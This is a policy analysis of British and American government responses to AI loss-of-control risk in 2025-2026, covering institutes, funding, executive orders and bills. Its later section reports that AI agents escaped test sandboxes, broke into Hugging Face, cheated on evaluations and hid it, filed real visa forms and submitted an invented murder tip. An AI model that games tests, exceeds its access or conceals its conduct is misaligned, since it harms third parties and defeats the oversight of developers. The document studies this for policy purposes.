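Neither problem involves a spy, a terrorist or a rival state. The institute kept the word "security" without naming an enemy, which critics of the security frame had thought would be difficult. It did not define "our", but the word probably covers more than Britain, because foreign governments helped pay for the fund and researchers abroad received some of the money. The referent object, securitization theory's term for what is to be protected, is closer to humanity than to the nation.

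The UK government gave different reasons in its press releases. At the launch, it called a lack of trust "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption" and argued that solving alignment would remove that barrier and maintain Britain's competitive edge. Kyle mentioned national security but also promised growth, better public services and skilled jobs.

The UK government's February 2026 release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, does not mention national security. It promises quicker medical scans, higher productivity and new jobs. In it, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke of strong "safety foundations", a year after his government had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

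Securitization theory would predict roughly the opposite. It holds that officials use the language of security to persuade the audience that has to approve the money or the powers. Here the institute used it in instructions to researchers, most of whom already thought the work was worth doing, while ministers spoke to voters about trust and growth.

No public record shows which argument persuaded the ministers who approved the British contribution, but the other funders' statements are a hint. None of the seven representatives of partner organizations quoted in the two releases mentioned national security. The Canadian minister spoke about his country's economic future, AWS about trust, Schmidt Sciences about a great scientific challenge, and Anthropic and OpenAI about understanding and controlling more capable systems. People choose such words for publicity, so they are weak evidence of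 motive. But if the word "security" had attracted these partners, at least one of them would probably have used it.

Most likely, ministers justified the institute's existence and general budget mainly on security grounds, and the partners then joined one of its programmes because they already cared about alignment or wanted people to trust AI. The White House had called for similar research a week before the launch, also on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use.

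Building trust in AI is a legitimate reason to fund alignment research, but not a reliable one. People may come to trust a model that hides the wrong aims. A government that only wanted people to adopt AI would then see no need for more research, while one worried about collective security would still have a reason to keep funding it.

### The round that did not open

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute said that a second funding round would open that summer, and the institute's website still said so in March. By 13 August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and that it expected to offer other academic grants.

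The institute gave no reason in the notice. One possible cause is that summer's government reorganization. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that he dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. Applicants to the first round had used the old department's funding portal, so a new round might have needed new systems as well as new approval. The notice appeared within weeks of the transfer, but that could be a coincidence.

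A shortage of money or staff could also explain the change. Each of the 60 projects can ask the institute's alignment team for advice, and another 60 would double that work. The partners may not have offered enough money for a second round. Or the institute may prefer to run smaller grants on its own terms, as it does with its Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists cyberattacks and AI misuse as examples of the Challenge Fund's subjects. If later grants follow that model, alignment researchers could lose funding even if the institute's total spending on academics stayed the same.

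The cancellation does not mean that the institute was short of money. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million. Even if British taxpayers had provided all of the Alignment Project's initial £15 million, that would have been about 6 per cent of the £240 million. Alignment grants were therefore a small part of Britain's spending on the institute, though the institute also pays its own alignment researchers.

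On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. The research funding may cover alignment grants, but the Treasury did not name them. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that a further £40 million will create a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents.

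| Security spending in the October 2026 Budget | Amount | How it would help with a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Hardly at all, unless the model caused an outbreak |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Tests could reveal misalignment, and research could address its causes |
| Centre for finding flaws in important computer systems | £70 million | It would close openings that an escaped agent could use |
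| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | It would improve defences against an escaped agent |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | It would investigate and respond after an incident |

Only the institute's £120 million seems likely to fund research on why models learn the wrong aims, and probably only part of it will. Critics of the security frame predicted that most of the money would go to biological and cyber threats, and they were largely right about this Budget. But the £40 million unit for rogue agents, AI systems that act without orders, is a larger commitment than the whole Alignment Project.

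By then, ministers had begun to refer openly to loss of control. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the government would look at protecting hospitals and utilities from "AI loss of control risk" through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, and that it wanted a way to report near misses. The government was only planning to explore these measures, but the plans distinguished failures of AI systems from malicious use much more clearly than the February 2025 announcement had.

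Recent security incidents probably had more to do with this than the institute's name, because a government responding to them would have wanted an expert institute whatever it was called. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the new funding alongside incidents that involved OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. It also mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

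### The name or the people

The Alignment Project shows that an institute with a security name can fund alignment research, but not that the name helped. The researchers and managers the institute hired before February 2025 may simply have continued work they already thought important.

There is good evidence for this. Hogarth was chair before and after the renaming. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had helped establish the institute and build its research programme, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The timing also fits, because organizing a group of outside funders and writing a research agenda for fields from economics to cognitive science usually takes months. People at the institute had therefore probably started thinking about the fund by the time of the renaming, or soon afterwards.

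The British government has also funded AI safety research without presenting it as a security matter. ARIA, a public agency for ambitious research, announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme began before the institute changed its name and is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project.

The name may still have helped indirectly. The Center for AI Policy observed in 2025 that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. Bias and freedom of speech are also contentious. By giving those subjects to other programmes, Kyle may have made the institute harder to attack as a political project, and he left its scientists free to continue with the rest. It is plausible that the staff decided what to study and the name protected them, but nobody has shown that the institute was in danger under its old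 name.

The institute's survival through changes of government is weaker evidence than it first appears that the security name protected it. It was still called the AI Safety Institute when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Under its security name, it has survived only a change of prime minister within the Labour Party, from Starmer to Burnham, and no government hostile to its work has yet had the chance to close it. Burnham did bring the institute into the Cabinet Office, close to the centre of power, and let Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister he kept from Starmer's government, attend Cabinet. But he moved it together with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, and he said he did so to speed up adoption.

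The institute depends on its people and could lose them. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, but remains vice-chair. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganize their departments at random. The institute's next leaders will have £120 million more to spend, but there is no public commitment to another round of alignment grants. If they fund one after the people who built the institute have gone, that will be better evidence than the first round could provide that misalignment has a lasting place in British security policy.

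## What survived the change of administration in Washington

The American AI Safety Institute has had a harder change of government than its British counterpart, because Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 promising less regulation of AI. His predecessor, Joe Biden, had included loss of control in two presidential documents. Trump revoked one on his first day and left the other in place for more than sixteen months. The institute kept its budget under a new name. Concern about control reappeared in later documents, mostly in requirements for AI that the government itself uses.

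### What Biden ordered

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) imposed special duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general models that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. As examples of the danger, the order listed two kinds of misuse (helping non-experts to obtain weapons such as pathogens, and enabling powerful cyberattacks) and models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". CNAS (2023) counted all three as potential national security risks, so loss of control had a place in American security policy well before the Gladstone report came out.

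The wording does not specify who is evading. A model might deceive its operators because it had learned the wrong aims, or a criminal might use a model to hide from the authorities. Only the first case is misalignment, though testers would look for much the same skill in both.

Biden required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests, including any on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". He did this under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Until officials set a different threshold, the requirement applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

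The reporting duty was limited. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. A company whose model did copy itself had to tell the government, but did not need permission to release the model.

A year later Biden went further in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. He accepted that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. He told the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The institute was to try to test at least two models within 180 days, partly to see whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious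 behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. The second ability is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues later called an intelligence recursion.

Misuse still received most of the attention. The institute had to write guidance for developers on five topics, three about misuse and two about general risk management. Biden also asked for classified tests, which can draw on secret intelligence, but only for cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats. In 2025, Mark Beall asked Congress for classified tests for loss of control as well.

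Biden also told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, and named interpretability as one possible subject. A president can't appropriate money by memorandum, so the agencies would have had to pay for the research from budgets Congress had already set.

### Revoked, replaced or left alone

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. That duty was the only part of either document that required private companies to tell the government anything about a model escaping control.

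NSM-25 remained in force until June 2026, for three months under Biden and more than sixteen under Trump. Its 180-day deadlines fell in April 2025, so it was up to Trump's officials to meet them. That the memorandum remained in force is little evidence of whether they did. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recalls that soon after taking office, Trump told senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI.

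Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires defence and intelligence agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the memorandum, a system is steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it works towards the goals they set, which is close to a definition of alignment. A system is controllable if people can watch what it does and correct it when necessary, and an agency that could no longer do so would have lost control in the ordinary sense. Agencies must prioritise research on both steerability and controllability.

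These definitions are clearer than anything on the subject in Biden's order, but they apply to fewer systems. NSPM-11 governs the AI that security agencies develop or use, whereas Biden had wanted the institute to test frontier models before their public release. A model that a company uses only to design its successor falls outside the new requirements until an agency wants to use it.

Trump was also concerned about a different loss of control, in which a supplier disables or changes a system the government relies on. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Commanders have good reason to want the rule, because without it a manufacturer might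 switch off their equipment during a war. But if a developer discovered after delivery that its model had been hiding failed tasks, it would need official permission to correct the military's copy, and might have to ask for it in the middle of an operation.

Readers of the memorandum disagree about how much changed. *Speed Over Caution*, from Small Wars Journal (2026), describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations see less of a break. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, thinks Trump treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Klare even finds the administration more cautious than before.

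Much of the disagreement arises because they compare different things. Horowitz compares the two presidents' rules for military use, which both make commanders responsible. Klare compares Trump in 2026 with Trump in 2025. For loss of control, Nguyen's observation about who does the testing matters most. Biden assigned frontier-model testing to a civilian standards body, while Trump has brought testing inside the security agencies. Those agencies will see more classified evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to learn the results. Both memoranda also have classified annexes, which might cover misalignment more fully than the public texts do.

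### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The new administration's dislike of the word "safety" was public by February 2025, when Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. On 3 June, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he still gave the renamed centre a national security role.

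CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those are the first three subjects on Biden's 2024 list. The fourth, system autonomy, is missing, although NSM-25 was still in force and assigned it to the institute. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and an official who wanted to test for autonomy could have argued that laboratory experiments had already demonstrated it. The statement mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in AI systems made by adversaries.

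Supporters of the institute emphasised continuity. In an article by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Such praise is partly tactical, since calling a programme bipartisan makes it harder to abolish. Carson was right that the testing continued, but he was describing work on security vulnerabilities and model capabilities, and an institute can do much of that work without investigating a model's goals.

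CAISI's published work does not show whether it tests models for misalignment. The evaluations that the Wilson Center cited were all of Chinese models. CAISI has people who could test for misalignment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, and that many people think its technical staff are among the best in Washington. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so it could be running such tests without the public knowing.

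CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had realized he once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, became acting head. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask about the lack of a permanent leader. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so even its work on a foreign adversary was not safe from interference.

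Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan spread over two years brings its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The system cards (safety reports) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

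CAISI's advice, which no law requires anyone to follow, has also had little influence. Transformer describes it as peripheral to the administration's 2026 decisions about which frontier models companies could release.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The text released by the House Science Committee (2026) would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and have it measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The bill allows $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the figure should be closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to raise it.

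In July, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte, the sponsor of the main bill on CAISI, told a hearing that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. He used the term more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, but he was still justifying CAISI's existence by a danger that Lutnick's list left out.

### What Congress wrote into defence law

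The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the most direct statutory language on advanced AI and human control. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

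The committee must write a strategy for adopting such systems, covering technical and policy guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". The strategy must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". An override would be useful even without a foreign enemy, and it addresses loss of control more directly than most of what witnesses had asked Congress for. Two of the committee's other duties concern adversaries' pursuit of AGI and defences against their use of it.

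Lawfare points out that the act does not define AGI, so the Pentagon could decide that the question is still remote. The committee can only study and recommend. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, before the current presidential term is over.

The same act covers reliability at greater length. It creates the framework for assessing AI models that CNAS welcomed and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a task force on sandboxes for the Pentagon's own AI experiments. Another section directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

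Congress is still negotiating the final act for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate version that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility for autonomous weapons and military AI, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. The House Rules Committee (2026) received one amendment on the risks of autonomy in advanced AI, including weapons that select targets "without meaningful human control". Another would direct analysts to track how close adversaries are to AGI. Neither amendment will take effect unless the final act includes it.

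"Human control" in these weapons provisions usually means that a person approves the use of force. This approval is valuable, but a person can approve every strike while relying on a system that has learned to recommend the wrong targets.

The table sets out what each text asked for.

| Text and its fate | Work on misuse | Work on reliability | Work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Companies report tests for biological weapons and hacking | Guidelines for testing models | Companies report any tests for self-replication |
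| Biden's memorandum, 2024 (replaced June 2026) | Classified tests for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological threats | Research on robust and reliable systems | Voluntary tests for autonomy |
| Commerce's statement on CAISI, 2025 | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary standards | None named for American models |
| Defence act for 2026 | Guidance against theft; study of adversaries' AI | Pentagon framework for assessing models | Strategy that covers human override, due January 2027 |
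| Trump's memorandum, 2026 | Help for companies against theft and copying | Standard tests; research on reliability | Research on steering and controlling the government's own AI |

The first two columns changed fairly little between administrations. The third still covered the same subject, but its scope narrowed from models that any company might build to systems that the government uses. By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every measure in that column aimed at private developers was voluntary or no longer in effect.

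### Why one change of president can't isolate the cause

Whether a topic sounded like national security or like safety does not explain very well why reliability survived and loss of control shrank. Biden based the reporting duty on a defence law and justified it by national defence, but Trump ended it within hours of taking office. Biden also put tests for autonomy in a national security memorandum, but Lutnick left them off his list.

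Having a basis in statute doesn't explain the pattern either. The AI Safety Institute had none and still survived the end of the administration that created it, though Congress helped by continuing to fund it. Trump himself signed the law behind the Pentagon's steering committee, so the committee has not yet been through a change of president.

What survived depended partly on personnel. Christiano gives CAISI expertise in alignment, whatever its remit. Burns apparently lost his post because of his former employer, which has little to do with how anyone described the dangers of AI.

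Models could also do far more in June 2026 than in January 2025, and agencies were giving them more work. A Democratic president might well have asked for controllable military AI by then, possibly sooner. Obernolte's remark about OpenAI shows how quickly an incident can get a politician talking about loss of control again, without any earlier change in framing.

Britain is a rough comparison. Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name in the first half of 2025, and both left loss of control off the list of risks they announced. The British institute then raised £27 million for alignment research, while CAISI struggled to keep a director. The new names were too similar to explain that difference. Money, staff and ministers' attitudes are likelier explanations, but two countries are too few to show which is right.

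Researchers could learn more by comparing individual tasks than by comparing presidents. Biden gave agencies dozens of AI tasks in the two documents. For each one, a researcher could record whether Biden justified it by national security, whether a statute or budget line supported it, whether the same official was still in charge, and whether the work was continuing in 2026. If tasks with a security justification survived more often than similar tasks without one, that would be some evidence that the justification helped them survive. The evidence would be imperfect, because Biden's officials may have used security arguments mainly for work they expected Republicans to keep.

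## What Washington did after AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026

In the second half of 2026, American officials had to respond to AI agents that had broken into real companies and sent made-up forms to real public offices without being told to. No foreign enemy was to blame. The Trump administration responded mainly by asking AI companies to police themselves and to report such incidents quickly. These steps addressed misalignment, but the legally binding measures still dealt with criminals and hostile states.

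### What the agents did, and why

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its frontier models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) recounts that the agents got out of their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of internal data and some login credentials, which Hugging Face then revoked.

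OpenAI first explained that the agents were trying to cheat by obtaining the answers. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good score and had no separate aim of attacking Hugging Face or taking power from anyone. That makes the break-in a severe case of reward hacking, the same fault as in the robotic arm that only appeared to hold an object. But the agents also spent days hiding their cheating, as METR's president told the Senate, so they were not easy to supervise even though their aim was modest.

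Cheating is common among frontier models. CNAS reports that METR found cheating in at least one in six of the models' successes on its hardest tasks. In July the British AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article that the congressman reposted. OpenAI's agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models had internet access because an outside contractor had given it to them by mistake. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger evidence of what models can do, but Anthropic's shows that a careless setup can let models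 reach outside companies without having to escape.

Anthropic then searched more widely and found milder cases. Its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic described one test in which a model could not use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

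In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a witness account and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic thought the model had only been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone.

None of these cases was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people stopped the agents or the agents' actions came to nothing. How long the companies took to notice is more worrying. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. OpenAI apparently learned of its agents' attack from the victim.

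Washington's main responses differ in what they address and in how much they require of companies:

| Response | Date in 2026 | What it mainly addresses | What it requires of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Misuse, above all hacking | Nothing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June | Misuse and misalignment | Prompt reports, if it becomes law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Any system that becomes dangerous | The ability to shut systems down, if it becomes law |
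| Senator Hawley's investigation | September | The conduct of OpenAI and its agents | Answers to a Senate inquiry |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Misuse and misalignment | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Rivalry first, then the other two | Prompt reports, with no stated penalty |
| Justice Department task force | 5 November | Misuse | Obedience to existing law |

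### An order written with hackers in mind

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about six weeks before the break-in. It was the government's newest arrangement for examining frontier models when the agents escaped, and officials have been building on it since.

Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft had asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The signed order asks for a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both versions explicitly forbid such a system (Tech Policy Press,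 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run essential services. AI companies had already begun to release models in stages like this. At the House cybersecurity hearing that Hendrix transcribed, the chairman said one model was judged too dangerous for the public, and about 50 large companies had received it to find and fix flaws in their software.

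This arrangement measures what a model can do but not what it is inclined to do, so it would cover a reliable model that hacks well but not a deceptive one that hacks badly. OpenAI's agents were probably skilled enough to qualify, but the order would still have done little about them. Participation is voluntary, and the 30 days come just before a release, whereas the agents escaped during the company's own testing. A developer can ask the government about a model still under development, but it doesn't have to.

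The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents", but this does little to address agents that break in without being told to.

Parts of the order would still help against escaped agents. It sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through unknown flaws, and repairing such flaws works as well against escaped agents as against Chinese spies. But neither misalignment nor loss of control appears in the text. The order's statement of policy refers to "external threats", theft by adversaries and American dominance in AI.

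The Office of Rep. Lieu article reports that a White House official said agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the government had not published the text. In September, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that the review's terms remained unclear and that people in the industry doubted its force.

### What the bills would change

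Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before anyone had heard of the break-in. It would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious incidents. Companies would have to report misaligned agents as well as stolen models, so the bill would be useful even if there were no threat of espionage.

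If the law's seven-day deadline ran from discovery, Anthropic would have had until 5 October to report the Philadelphia tip, assuming it counted as a safety incident. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The law would not have shortened the 72 days before the discovery, because the deadline would not yet have started.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu, has a similar limit. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model in an emergency. Lieu told CNN that if companies can't manage that, people might as well go to an island in the South Pacific and wait for the apocalypse. Such a switch addresses loss of control directly, because an operator can use it whatever the cause of the danger. But OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time in July, and nobody did because nobody there knew what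 the agents were doing.

Both bills therefore depend on companies watching their own models closely. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer to requiring such monitoring. It would make developers publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks and undergo audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. An auditor could ask how long an agent might misbehave before an engineer found out, and ask to see the alarm tested.

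The Straits Times reported that none of these bills appeared close to passing when Congress returned on 14 September, with four working days left in the House before the election campaign. Senators from both parties were working on another bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had not published a text. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

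Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and chaired the hearing on rogue agents at the end of that month. His investigation concerns the behaviour of American AI agents and the company that ran them, with no foreign power involved, so it addresses loss of control more directly than most of what the executive branch has done. A Senate committee can also demand documents that a company would rather not publish. But Republicans will lose the chairmanships in January, and a Democratic chair will then decide whether to continue the investigation.

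### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to adopt safety policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of controls and audits. The companies are to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works and fix any faults. The rest of the plan is outside scrutiny and oversight by company boards.

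One part of the first layer deals directly with what happened in July. The companies agreed to controls that prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The accord treats this danger, which comes from the model itself, alongside weapons threats. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so a company that kept to the accord would monitor an unreleased model, which the June order leaves mostly to the company's discretion.

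The accord's drawback is that nobody can make a company comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. Crowell & Moring thinks the White House had moved away from the closer scrutiny it seemed to want in June. Voluntary controls also failed in July, when OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents inside the test and believed it had done so. An outside auditor might have found the gap, but only with access to the test environment and a clear standard to apply. The accord is one page long and leaves almost all of those details to be decided later.

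In October the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord. The practical effect of the companies' promises will depend a good deal on whether this group writes down what an auditor must check.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he wants the government to use for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a Wall Street lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The task force is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence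 director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The task force's first problem did not involve foreign rivals. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action. On 9 October, the task force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration as taking a more active stance.

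The task force called this process "not optional", but PJ Media noted that the task force named no penalty for a company that stays silent. The task force's charter also suggests that the duty has no legal basis yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

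That list fits the visa case poorly. A model filled in a form on a public website. It did not hack the site, nobody had stolen the model, and no user had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The planned reporting system has the same problem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, is to build it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and "other issues". The kind of incident that led to the system would have to be reported under "other issues". A better form would cover anything a model did that its developer did not intend.

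The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to complete its work, so its report to Trump is due about 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The first two mostly concern misuse, but the third makes misalignment part of the federal government's main review of AI. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

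Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Banks keep careful records of their risks partly because examiners can read them and order changes. Clayton's task force has asked companies for similar openness but does not have similar powers. Trahan has complained that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wondered whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations.

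On 4 November, Michael promised that within a week or two the task force would publish a list of all the laws that already apply to AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he wanted partly to reassure the public and partly to stop "535 legislators" from writing something that "could kill the industry". The list would help companies that want to obey the law, but it would not require them to look for misaligned behaviour unless one of those laws already does.

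### Prosecutors return to misuse

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations and people who commit fraud or other crimes. It will coordinate investigations, suggest which cases prosecutors should prioritize, and advise on laws that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a statement by Todd Blanche, the attorney general, that the department would ensure AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

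This emphasis is natural because prosecutors need someone to prosecute. But ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Stephen Weiss, who helps lead the task force, also wants to press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. The department will also write guidance on judging whether a company's compliance measures are adequate. If prosecutors counted poor monitoring of agents against a company, they would indirectly give it a reason to look for misalignment, but so far this is only a possibility.

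### Whether losing the lead is the greater danger

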